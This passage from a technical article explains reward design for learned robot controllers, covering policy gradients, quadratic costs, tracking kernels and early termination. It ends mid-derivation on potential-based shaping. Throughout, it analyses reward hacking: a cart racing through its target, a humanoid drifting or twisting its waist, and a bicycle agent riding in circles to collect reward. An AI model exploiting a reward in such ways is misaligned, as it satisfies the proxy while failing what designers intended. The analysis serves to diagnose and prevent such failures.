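# Reward specification for learned controllers in physical systems

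## Learned controllers, rewards and reference trajectories

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical system and issues commands to steer it, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or the software that keeps a legged robot upright. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that turn measurements into commands themselves. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work with trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which gives one number per time step, and a training program adjusts the controller to make the total as large as it can. Reward specification is the task of writing the reward function so that a controller with a high total also does what the designer wants.

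### The control loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the policy (the learned controller, usually a neural network) turns the measurements into an action, and actuators such as motors carry it out. The plant moves and the loop repeats, often dozens of times a second.

A cart stands at rest on a straight, level track, one metre from a mark. Its motor can accelerate it by at most 1 m/s² in either direction, and it must move to the mark and stop there. Lee (2026) uses a nearly identical example in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a robot that drives up to a docking station. The state consists of the distance p from the mark and the velocity v, and the action is an acceleration a. Over a short time step h, p changes by h·v and v changes by h·a, plus a random disturbance.

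A state must contain everything about the past that helps predict what happens next. The cart's position alone is not enough, because it does not show whether the cart is about to roll past the mark. The observation is what the sensors measure, and it may contain less information than the state.

Lee's reward for docking is −(w₁p² + w₂v² + w₃a²), where p is the robot's distance from the station, v its velocity and a its acceleration. The reward is highest when the robot sits still at the station. The coefficients are penalty weights, which set how much each term counts relative to the others. With w₁ = 1 and w₃ = 0.1, accelerating at 1 m/s² lowers the reward as much as being 32 cm from the station. Control engineers drop the minus sign and minimise the expression as a cost, a convention from optimal control.

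The return is the sum of an episode's discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of a simulated humanoid, uses γ = 0.99 with 50 decisions per second, so a reward 1.4 seconds ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. Lee is right to treat the discount factor as part of the objective, because changing it can change which behaviour is best even when the reward function stays the same.

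### How training uses the return

Policy-gradient methods, which are used to train most of the controllers discussed here, learn from the return alone and don't require data on which acceleration was correct. During training, the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, such as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and draws each action from it at random. The program runs a batch of episodes, computes the return from each step onward, and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions followed by high returns more probable. It estimates the gradient of the expected return as the average over episodes of Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), where Gₜ is the return from step t and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability density of the action drawn. Lee derives this estimator, known as REINFORCE, in full.

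Suppose the policy draws its starting acceleration from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. In one episode it draws 0.7 and ends with a return of −4, and in another it draws 0.3 and ends with −6. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is the deviation from the mean divided by the squared spread, here +5 and −5. Multiplying by the returns gives −20 and +30, so together the episodes move the mean up, towards the acceleration with the higher return, although the first alone would have moved it down. Such estimates are noisy, so practical methods first subtract a prediction of the average return from each return. With −5 subtracted, each episode contributes +5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common default in robotics, adds a limit on how much an update can gain by changing the action probabilities.

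The formula does not differentiate the plant or the reward, so the reward can be almost any rule that a computer can evaluate. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through the numbers in Gₜ, so if two behaviours earn the same return, nothing in training favours the one the designer had in mind.

### Training in simulation

Trial and error on a real machine is slow and can cause damage. He and Xu (2026), in their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, call simulation the cheapest source of experience in robotics. It is also fast, and failures in it are safe. They describe how Rudin and colleagues (2022) trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal on thousands of simulated copies at once, in under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and then ran it on the real robot. *Beyond Reward Hacking* trains a humanoid on a single laptop graphics card,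 gathering 24 steps from each of 2,048 parallel simulations before every update, or about 16 minutes of robot time in total. In simulation, the reward function can also use quantities that a real robot may have no sensors for, such as exact velocities and contact forces.

Learning in a model first predates these tools. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a model of a real helicopter's dynamics and used it to learn hovering and several competition manoeuvres.

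No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists what simulators leave out or simplify, including bending links, slipping contacts and batteries whose voltage sags under load. Delay is easy to overlook. Many simulators stop the physics while the policy computes, but a real cart travelling at 1 m/s moves 5 cm during a 50-millisecond delay. The paper also warns that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors.

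Domain randomisation is the usual defence. The designer trains the policy on many simulated carts, drawing each one's mass, friction, sensor noise and delay from chosen ranges, so that the policy has to work across all of them. In He and Xu's account, Peng and colleagues (2018) randomised mass, friction, damping and latency and got a policy that pushed objects on real hardware without further training. Tan and colleagues (2018) found that randomising the dynamics was not enough for a quadruped; they first had to improve the model of its motors. Lee notes that a policy trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, which is a drawback when the task is accurate tracking. Randomisation also protects only against variation in the parameters the designer chose to vary, and *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this limit applies even to versions that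 adjust the ranges automatically.

All of this varies the plant and leaves the reward alone. A badly written reward is just as badly written in every randomised copy.

### Three rewards for one task

A designer can express "go to the mark and stop" as a numerical reward in several ways, and the choice affects how hard the policy is to train and what the cart does.

The most literal version gives 1 when the cart is at rest at the mark, within some tolerance, and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode on success. This sparse reward is easy to write and doesn't prescribe how the cart should reach the mark. It is hard to learn from because an untrained cart moving at random will almost never come to rest within a centimetre of the mark, and when every return is zero, the gradient estimate above is exactly zero. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning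 Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) puts sparsity first in its list of pitfalls for this reason. It also gives a grid-world example with +10 at the goal and −1 for every other step, which favours reaching the goal quickly but still gives the same return to all failed episodes of the same length.

Discounting already favours speed in the plain 0-or-1 version. At 50 steps per second and γ = 0.99, arriving after two seconds earns about 0.37 and arriving after four earns 0.13, so the best policy is the fastest one. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) derives the fastest policy for a brick on a frictionless surface, which is to accelerate fully towards the goal and then brake fully, timed to stop exactly there. For the cart this takes two seconds. If the cart were carrying a full glass of water, this motion would probably spill it.

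A dense reward gives graded feedback at every step, and the obvious choice is a penalty on distance from the target. An episode that gets halfway then scores better than one that goes the wrong way, so the learner gets useful feedback from the start. This reward also changes the motion. For a cost of squared distance plus squared velocity plus squared acceleration, Tedrake gives the optimal acceleration as −p − √3·v, where p is position relative to the target and v is velocity. Starting from rest a metre away, a cart under this rule is still 35 cm short after two seconds and about 4 cm short after four. It approaches gently and in theory never comes completely to rest.

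Whether that is better than the violent two-second dash depends on what the designer wanted, and the designer now has to express that preference through the weights. A distance penalty can also mislead the controller when a robot must temporarily move away from the goal to reach it, for example to back out of a corner. Adding such terms to make learning easier is called reward shaping, and Lee advises continuing to check them against task completion.

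In the last version, the designer draws up a reference trajectory, a list of where the cart should be at each moment, and penalises the tracking error, the gap between the actual and planned positions. The trajectory determines details that the other two rewards leave open, such as the top speed and arrival time. A four-second plan that accelerates evenly for the first half and brakes evenly for the second needs only 0.25 m/s². The feedback is dense, and it stays informative when the route is indirect because the plan already includes the detour.

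The work moves to planning, because someone has to produce a trajectory the plant can follow. Covering the metre in 1.5 seconds, for example, would take 1.8 m/s², which the motor cannot deliver, so the penalty would include an error that no policy can remove. The policy also needs a clock or the current reference among its inputs, since the correct position after one second is wrong after three. If somebody holds the cart back for a second, the reference keeps advancing and the reward favours rushing to catch up, whereas a person would probably just start again from the current position.

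### When the written reward is the wrong one

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The proxy reward is what the training program receives. *Beyond Reward Hacking* defines a proxy more broadly, as any computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of a physical target, including the scores people use to evaluate a finished policy. Misspecification occurs when the proxy ranks some behaviours differently from the intended objective.

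Suppose the cart's success test checks position but not velocity. A cart at full acceleration reaches the mark after 1.4 seconds, moving at 1.4 m/s, and receives a return of 0.49, while a cart that brakes and stops at the mark receives 0.37. The reward is misspecified as soon as the designer writes it, before any training. When training then finds the policy that races through the mark, this is reward hacking, because the policy scores higher on the proxy but does worse on the intended objective.

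A reward can be misspecified even when no term is missing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that includes misweighting, where every relevant term is present but the relative weights are wrong. The paper's test cases include a traffic controller whose proxy replaces commuting time with velocity, a plausible substitute but a different quantity.

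Misspecification need not lead to hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. But as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy does any harm. Learners often stop well short of the best policy for their reward, so a loophole can go unused until a better learner or a longer run finds it.

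A learned controller can also behave badly because of its simulator or its learning algorithm, and these faults need different repairs from a bad reward. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* shows how to tell the three apart, using the Stanford autonomous helicopter with squared distance from the desired position as the cost. If the policy flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is at fault. If it also flies badly in simulation, the next step is to score a good human pilot with the same cost function. If the pilot gets a lower cost than the policy, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot flies better but gets an equal or higher cost, the cost function is wrong. Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) applies the same comparison to landing a helicopter with its engine off, where the reward has to trade off a bumpy landing against missing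 the chosen spot.

A person driving the cart by remote control might stop it on the mark in 2.4 seconds, for a return of 0.30. The policy that races through the mark gets 0.49 under a success test that ignores velocity, so the reward is wrong because it scores racing through above stopping. If the test had included velocity, the policy would have earned nothing for passing the mark, and the fault would lie with the learning.

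If a worse behaviour scores higher than a better one, the reward is misspecified. A higher score for the better behaviour shows only that the learner failed to maximise the reward, and the policy that does maximise it may still be one nobody wants. A policy can also score highly without having learned the intended goal. If the mark was always to the right during training, a policy that simply drives right earns full reward there but fails when the mark is on the left. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the remedy here is more varied training.

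Simulator errors can look like reward hacking, since both produce high scores and useless behaviour. Running the policy on the real plant and computing the same reward there helps distinguish them. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A policy that exploits a simulator error loses its return on the real machine. The cart that races through the mark also does so on a real track and earns much the same return, so its performance gap is close to zero. Good transfer is therefore evidence about the simulator's accuracy, but little evidence about whether the reward is well specified.

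### Kinds of evidence

Derivations and theorems give the firmest conclusions about what a reward favours. They hold for every plant and policy that meets their assumptions, but they often assume an exact model or a perfect optimiser, conditions that a trained network doesn't meet. Controlled experiments don't assume a perfect optimiser. Researchers change the reward, keep the plant and training method fixed, and measure the effect. Most of these experiments run in simulation, where the intended objective must itself be a formula that the experimenters choose.

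When a learned controller works on a real robot or drone, it shows that the reward was good enough under the test conditions. It seldom shows that the reward was the reason for the success, because the team usually tuned the simulator, the randomisation and the reward together. Recorded failures prove that a particular mistake can happen, but not how often. Surveys of published rewards document what designers write down, but not whether it works.

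Replication is rare across the field. He and Xu graded one central claim about transfer from each of 185 robot-learning papers in a hand-picked collection. In 145 papers, the comparison isolated the factor that the paper claimed was beneficial. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

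## What tracking penalties make a controller do

For a few simple plants, a designer can work out on paper which controller minimises a given cost, without a simulator or a training run, so everything the controller does follows from the cost. *Optimization-Based Control* (Murray, 2010) derives the standard case, the linear quadratic regulator. Its cost at each instant is e'Qe + u'Ru, where e is the list of tracking errors, u is the list of control inputs, and Q and R are matrices of penalty weights. When Q and R are diagonal, this is a weighted sum of squares such as q₁e₁² + q₂e₂² + ru². If the plant is linear and the cost accumulates indefinitely, the best controller is also linear and multiplies each error by a fixed number called a gain.

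### The cart under a quadratic cost

Suppose the cart from the earlier example has no limit on its motor. Control engineers call it a double integrator, because acceleration accumulates into velocity and velocity into position. The cost penalises qp² + ru², where p is the distance from the mark, u is the acceleration, and q and r are weights. It has no term for the velocity, v.

Suppose that the cost still to come, under the best controller, is V = ap² + 2bpv + cv². While the cart moves, it incurs cost at the rate qp² + ru², and under the best controller V falls at exactly that rate. Any other acceleration makes the two rates add up to more than zero. So the expression

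qp² + ru² + 2apv + 2bv² + 2u(bp + cv)

must have a minimum of zero over u. Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(bp + cv)/r. Putting this back leaves terms in p², v² and pv, and since they must cancel for every position and velocity, each coefficient is zero by itself. The p² terms give b² = qr, the v² terms give c² = 2br, and the pv terms give a = bc/r. The gains are therefore b/r = √(q/r) on position and c/r = √(2√(q/r)) on velocity. Luders (2010), in *Recitation # 8*, a handout for an MIT control course, reaches the same gains through the matrix form of these equations.

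With q/r = 16, an error of 25 cm is penalized as much as an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the controller is u = −4p − 2.83v. The cart then behaves like a mass on a damped spring with a natural frequency of 2 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.707. (At a ratio of 0 it would swing back and forth forever, and 1 is the lowest ratio with no overshoot.) Starting from rest a metre away, it reaches its furthest point, 4 cm past the mark, after 2.2 seconds and then settles back. Murray calls this damping ratio a good tradeoff between speed and overshoot.

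The controller brakes even though velocity is not penalized, because speed at the mark produces position error a moment later. With r = 1, a cart that passes the mark at 1 m/s will still incur a total penalty of c = 2.83. If the designer adds a velocity weight s, Luders's solution keeps the position gain and raises the velocity gain to √(s/r + 2√(q/r)). When all three weights equal 1, the gains are 1 and √3, as they were under the dense reward. With q = 16 and r = 1, a velocity weight of 8 raises the damping ratio to 1 and removes the overshoot.

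Leaving out the position weight, by contrast, reduces the position gain to zero, as Luders points out. The controller then only brings the velocity to zero, so the cart stops wherever it happens to be. This happens because velocity measurements do not determine the cart's distance from the mark, although position errors over time do determine its velocity. Murray gives the general condition that the penalised quantities must make the whole state observable. Otherwise, the controller can stay in some states away from the target without penalty.

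The natural frequency is the fourth root of q/r, so making the cart respond twice as fast takes sixteen times the position weight. If the cart starts a metre from its target, this raises its initial acceleration from 1 to 4 m/s², which the real cart's motor cannot deliver. Once the motor saturates, the formula no longer gives the best controller. Murray recommends starting with Bryson and Ho's rule, which sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable, and then adjusting the weights by trial and error. He applies the idea to a simplified jump jet, treating a 1 cm horizontal error as equally bad as a 10 cm vertical one, so the horizontal weight is 100 times the vertical weight. The horizontal response became much faster, with a small oscillation and quite large control forces.

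### Many costs, one controller

The gains depend only on the ratio of q to r. Doubling every weight doubles the total penalty for every behaviour, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. This is the simplest example of two different penalties having the same best controller, but there are others.

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) worked in reverse, asking for all the costs that make a given control law optimal. He answered this for linear plants with one input, constant gains and quadratic costs. The cart shows why many costs can share the same optimal control law. Adding a term kpv to its cost, with k positive, penalizes the cart for moving away from the mark and rewards it for approaching, but the best gains stay the same. This is because pv is the rate at which p²/2 changes, so over a complete trip from p₀ to rest at the mark, the term adds up to −kp₀²/2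 by any route. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.

Some controllers are not optimal for any sensible cost. Solving the formula for the velocity weight gives r(k₂² − 2k₁), where k₁ is the gain on position and k₂ is the gain on velocity. A position gain of 4 and a velocity gain of 2 would therefore need a weight of −4r, which rewards speed. Any controller that gives the cart a damping ratio below 0.707 is suboptimal for every quadratic cost with non-negative weights.

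A fixed end time can remove much of the ambiguity. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that, over a finite horizon, the sequence of closed-loop matrices determines Q uniquely if the horizon has at least two more steps than the plant has states, which means at least four steps for the cart. The gains change as the end time approaches, and these changes provide information that constant gains lack. For example, the extra term kpv no longer cancels, because the cart may not have reached its target by the end time. But the theorem requires a linear plant and the exact closed-loop behaviour at every step. Someone who watches a skilled pilot for a few minutes has neither, so they can narrow down the pilot's objective but not identify it.

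### Following a moving reference

To make the plant follow a trajectory, Murray replaces the state x by x − x_d and the input u by u − u_d, where x_d is the desired state and u_d is the input that produces it. Suppose the plan has the cart accelerating at 0.25 m/s², but the designer forgets u_d. A controller with gains of 4 on position error and 2.83 on velocity error accelerates the cart only when there is an error, so the cart settles 0.25/4 m, or about 6 cm, behind the plan. Adding u_d to the controller's output removes the lag. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, train a network to output corrections to a reference control input. When the network outputs zero, the aircraft still flies the planned manoeuvre if the air is calm and the model is exact.

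A policy that follows a timed reference needs the time, the current reference, or the phase of the motion (how far the plan has progressed) as an input. Without any of these, it can fail completely. For example, if the plan is to wait at the start for one second and then leave, a deterministic policy whose only inputs are position and velocity receives the same input throughout the wait, so it either leaves immediately or never leaves.

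Published controllers often receive several of these inputs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that tracks a target moving along a looping curve. The controller observes the phase along each axis, the time step, the target's current position and velocity, and predictions of where the target will be next.

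A policy that sees the reference motion may simply replay it and fail when the surroundings differ, which is a reason to leave the reference out of the policy's inputs. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier humanoid system, HIL, used a tracking reward without showing the policy the reference, and that training converged only with difficulty. The humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* also climbs and vaults without seeing a reference, but during training a separate expert for each skill shows the policy which actions to take. Its depth camera and short-term memory can presumably replace a clock, since the distance to a box indicates how far the vault has progressed.

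### When ending the episode is the better deal

Training programs usually end a simulated episode when the robot falls, which is equivalent to giving it zero reward at every later step. Falling therefore lowers the robot's total reward if the later rewards would have been positive, but raises it if they would all have been penalties.

Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. If it carries on indefinitely, its total discounted penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With a crash penalty of 50, crashing immediately gives a lower total. The penalty for staying up for n more steps is 100·(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which passes 50 after only 69 steps, or 1.4 seconds at 50 decisions per second.

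A skilled policy with a penalty of 0.3 per step would accumulate a total of only 30 by staying up, less than it would by falling. But training starts with an unskilled policy. Once that policy has learned to fall immediately, it gathers almost no experience of the states in which it could have improved.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that if all rewards are negative, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves will take an action that leads to certain termination whenever one is available. If rewards are non-negative, it avoids such actions. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent that avoids termination seek it, although in episodes of fixed length the subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour. The theorems assume perfect knowledge and perfect optimisation, but the arithmetic behind them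 applies to any learner that compares returns.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how early termination changes the optimisation landscape for a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. Early termination adds false optima when the objective contains only costs, but it removes local optima and makes the search easier when rewards are positive or the controller receives an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step survived. The paper suggests adding an alive bonus or a termination penalty to fix the problem, and warns that published work has not stressed the danger enough.

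Learning suffers if the bonus is too small or too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a standard simulated two-legged walker, using one learning algorithm. The default of 1 clearly worked best. At 0 the learner had great difficulty finding any walking gait, and at 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. These numbers are specific to that walker, because whether a bonus is too large depends on the other reward terms.

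### Tracking kernels

Many robotics teams avoid the problem by changing the shape of the tracking term. A kernel such as exp(−e²/σ²) is 1 when the error e is zero and falls towards 0 as e grows past the width σ, but it never becomes negative.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) uses the logistic kernel K(x) = −1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ) as a cost because, with ordinary distance as the penalty, errors early in training were so large that falling became the more rewarding strategy. K is −0.25 at zero error and rises towards 0 as the error grows, so on this term alone even hopeless tracking has a slightly lower cost than falling. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adopts the same kernel for the same reason, and adds that it simplifies tuning. Every kernel has the same range, so the weights show the relative importance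 of the terms, and a separate factor inside the kernel sets how sensitive it is to error.

The best-known early example is *DeepMimic* (2018), from computer animation. It trained physically simulated characters to imitate recorded motion clips, including cartwheels and backflips, by rewarding closeness to the clip at each moment. If the torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended and the character received zero reward for the remainder. This deters falls because the tracking rewards are positive. With a tracking reward of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a fall forfeits up to 100 in discounted reward. Early termination also kept characters struggling on the ground from dominating the early data and taking up the network's capacity.

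The kernel's shape affects both small and large errors. In the table, x is the error divided by the width, and every kernel peaks at 1.

| Kernel | x = 0.1 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.0000001 |
| exp(−\|x\|) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1/(1 + x²) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| logistic, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The first row shows the drawback of a bounded reward. At an error of four kernel widths, the reward is practically zero, and moving a little closer to the target barely changes it. A quadratic penalty, by contrast, changes fastest when the error is largest. A narrow kernel therefore gives precision near the target but no guidance far away, and widening it provides that guidance but tolerates sloppy tracking.

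Designers often add together kernels of different widths. *Agile But Safe* (2024), on a fast four-legged robot, combines two kernels of the form 1/(1 + (e/σ)²), where e is the distance to the goal and σ is the width. The 2 m kernel encourages exploration towards the goal, and the 0.5 m kernel encourages stopping there. The wider kernel counts only in the last two seconds of the episode and the narrower one only in the last second, so they don't constrain the robot's route.

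The arm described by Jaswal and colleagues has three Gaussian kernels on the distance d between gripper and target:

0.6·exp(−½(d/0.02)²) + 0.3·exp(−½(d/0.05)²) + 0.1·exp(−½(d/0.15)²), with d in metres.

At an error of 20 cm, the total is 0.04, nearly all of it from the widest kernel. It rises to 0.12 at 10 cm, 0.30 at 5 cm and 0.74 at 2 cm. To succeed, the arm must keep its average error below 2 cm. A language model wrote this reward as part of an automated search. Even with this well-graded kernel, policies from ten fresh training runs succeeded only 45% of the time on average.

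Designers must also decide whether to add or multiply the kernels for different errors. *Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026), a system that designs robots to follow given hand motions, puts position and orientation errors into one exponent: exp(−e_p²/0.01 − e_o²/0.5), with e_p in metres and e_o in radians. This is the product of two kernels, so a gripper in exactly the right place but turned by 90° scores only 0.007. An equally weighted sum of the same kernels would give it about 0.5. The product therefore gives little reward to policies that do one half of the task perfectly and ignore the other. But while one error is large, the product also gives little reward for reducing the other error. With the gripper still turned by 90°, reducing the position error from 10 cm to zero adds 0.005 to the product and 0.32 to the sum.

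Even with kernels, the total reward can be negative, because designers still subtract penalties for torque, jerky motion and the like. Ha and colleagues therefore replace any negative total with zero, which they describe as common practice for preventing agents from ending episodes early. But wherever the penalties exceed the tracking reward, bad behaviour and slightly less bad behaviour both score zero, so the reward does not steer the learner toward the better one.

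### Rewards for an aircraft and for legged robots

Marquis and colleagues trained a controller for a small fixed-wing aircraft that flies figure-of-eight paths in simulated wind. The tracking reward is a sum of nine terms of the form k₁·exp(−k₂|e|):

- for the three rotation rates, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 1.0
- for the three attitude angles, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5.0
- for the three position coordinates, k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.37

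The reward for perfect tracking is 2.4 per step. A position term falls to half its value at an error of 1.9 m, and an attitude term at about 8°. The reward subtracts 0.2 times the squared change in the control commands, because learned policies often switch controls abruptly from one limit to the other, which wears out the actuators. It also adds 0.05·log(m + 10⁻⁶) for each of the four controls, where the margin m is 1 at the setting for steady flight and 0 at the control's limit. Holding one control at its limit reduces the reward by 0.69 per step, more than the 0.5 that an error in any single position coordinate can remove, so the controller will accept a large position error to keep some control authority in reserve.

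The tracking terms in Marquis and colleagues' reward punish small deviations, although they say they shaped the terms to avoid this. The function exp(−k|e|) is steepest at zero error, so a deviation of 10 cm lowers the reward by 0.018, about eighteen times as much as under a Gaussian kernel of the same half-width. This steeper penalty may well be an advantage.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, train walking policies in simulation for up to 50 different legged robots, which must follow commanded velocities. The two tracking terms are

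2·exp(−‖v − c‖²/0.25) + exp(−(ω − c_ω)²/0.25),

where v and c are the actual and commanded horizontal velocities, and ω and c_ω the actual and commanded turning rates. Nineteen penalties follow, with weights from 0.000005 on squared joint acceleration to 40 on exceeding joint limits. The range says little about importance because the units differ so much. The program phases the penalties in as the policy improves, clips the total at zero and adds a small alive bonus outside the clip. At the start of training the robot is thus rewarded almost purely for tracking.

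In this reward, the trade-off between velocity tracking and posture changes with the velocity error. With the penalties fully phased in, carrying the body 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 0.3, the same as a velocity error of 0.2 m/s. But when the robot is already 1 m/s off its command, another 0.2 m/s of error reduces the reward by only 0.03. A robot that tracks badly therefore has an incentive to give up more speed for a better posture, whereas a quadratic cost would push it the other way. The kernel also gives a robot 70% of the velocity reward for standing still when the command is 0.3 m/s.

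### Three failures on a simulated humanoid

*Beyond Reward Hacking* derives three ways that rewards of this kind fail and measures each on its simulated humanoid. The measurements come from a single network trained through four successive stages with one random seed. They show that each failure can occur in an ordinary training set-up, but with only one seed, any change measured after a remedy could be due to the remedy or to luck in training.

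The first failure is drifting when the commanded velocity is zero. At a small drift speed v, the kernel exp(−v²/σ²) loses only about v²/σ². Suppose drifting also brings a small benefit proportional to speed, for instance because stepping slightly forward is easier than balancing on the spot. Near zero, a proportional gain always exceeds a quadratic loss, so the best speed is above zero. If the gain is 0.5 per m/s and σ is 0.5 m/s, the best speed is about 6 cm/s. With the same σ, the kernel is still 0.85 at 0.2 m/s, and the trained humanoid crept forward on every zero command.

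The remedy for drift is a penalty term, −λ|v|, that applies only when the command is zero. Its slope is constant right up to v = 0, so standing still is a local optimum as long as λ exceeds the slope of the competing benefit. With a weight of 1.5, the humanoid drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s.

This failure occurs because the penalty is flat at zero error, whether or not it is bounded. A quadratic penalty is unbounded and just as flat there, and with gains of 4 and 2.83, a steady push of 0.25 m/s² would hold the cart about 6 cm from its target. Bohlinger and Peters's legged robots use a kernel of exactly the same width as the one that let the humanoid drift, although their posture penalties may keep them still. The aircraft's kernels in |e| are not flat at zero, so they already have the same effect as the remedy.

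The second failure occurs in the humanoid and resembles the cart that stops anywhere. If no reward term depends directly on a joint's angle, even a slight effect of that angle on the rest of the return determines where the joint goes. If that effect favors the same direction over the whole range, the best angle is at the end of the range. For rough terrain, the designer removed the penalty on the waist joint, following a configuration made for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step.

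The problem was not apparent from the training statistics. The policy with the twisted waist fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the corrected policy, and its average reward was higher, at 27.4 compared with 25.7. The reward comparison means little because the two rewards contain different terms, but the fall rates suggest that twisting helped the robot stay upright. The designer wanted the robot to face forwards but had not specified this in the reward.

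A quadratic penalty −μ(q − q₀)² on the joint angle q moves the best angle back inside the range if μ is large enough relative to the stray influence. The final version instead rewards the policy for tracking a commanded waist angle q*, which it observes. The command lies between −0.7 and 0.7 rad and is zero half of the time, and the tracking reward is exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²). With this reward, average waist error stayed between 0.057 and 0.067 rad in all four stages.

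The third failure came from an error in the reference trajectory, which the designer had written by hand. The humanoid was supposed to lift one leg and stand on the other. Every pose respected the joint limits, but the lifted pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that matched the pose would topple.

Falling carries a large penalty, so the best policy produces a motion that scores well on the tracking reward without making the robot fall. This can be a different kind of motion from the reference. The cart simply arrives late when its timetable is impossible, but the humanoid kept both feet on the ground instead of lifting one. The designer tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each improved the term it targeted, but none got the foot off the floor. Extra reward terms can change which of the possible motions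 scores best, but they cannot make the reference motion possible.

The average tracking error hid the failure. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, but the mean error over all joints and time steps was 0.06 to 0.07 rad, about 4°, because most joints had to move very little and the lift took up only part of the motion. The training program made the task harder when this mean was below 0.25 rad, so it did so at every opportunity. The paper recommends checking the largest error among the joints that move, as well as direct evidence of the outcome, such as almost no load on the lifted foot.

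The designer should repair the reference first. A simple test is whether the centre of mass lies above the supporting foot in every single-leg pose. Here, tilting the supporting leg by 20° reduced the offset between them from 21 cm to 2 cm. The designer should then play the repaired trajectory on the simulated robot without any learned policy, to check that it produces the intended contacts. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with recorded human motion, which often has floating contacts or physically impossible poses once adapted to a robot's body. They generate references for each obstacle that are dynamically feasible by construction, and their physical humanoid robot climbs and vaults.

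*Beyond Reward Hacking* then adds the repaired reference to the joint commands, as Marquis and colleagues do with the aircraft's control inputs, so the policy only has to learn corrections. Without any corrections, this reference kept the foot clear of the ground for the whole motion. A policy that had to learn the leg tilt from the tracking reward alone tilted the leg only 1° to 3°, when the motion required 20°.

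## What has been proved about proxy rewards

One of the oldest theorems about reward design identifies which terms can be added to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. The clearest example of the problem it addresses is a bicycle that rode in circles.

### The bicycle and the potential function

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

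Suppose the goal is 500 m away and the reward is 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer and 0 for moving away. Without discounting, riding straight there earns 500. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 m brings the bicycle 60 m closer and then takes it 60 m further away on each lap, so each lap earns 60. Nine laps earn 540, which is more than riding straight to the goal earns.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a general way to add rewards without changing which policy is optimal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the plant moves from s to s′. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, shows the effect in a toy problem where the reward is −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes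 the reward 2 for a forward step and leaves it at −1 for a backward step. Going back and forth then adds 1 to the total reward per pair of steps, and enough pairs add more than reaching the goal does. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the reward for a backward step is −4, and the pair totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Over an episode of T steps, the added terms sum to

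Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

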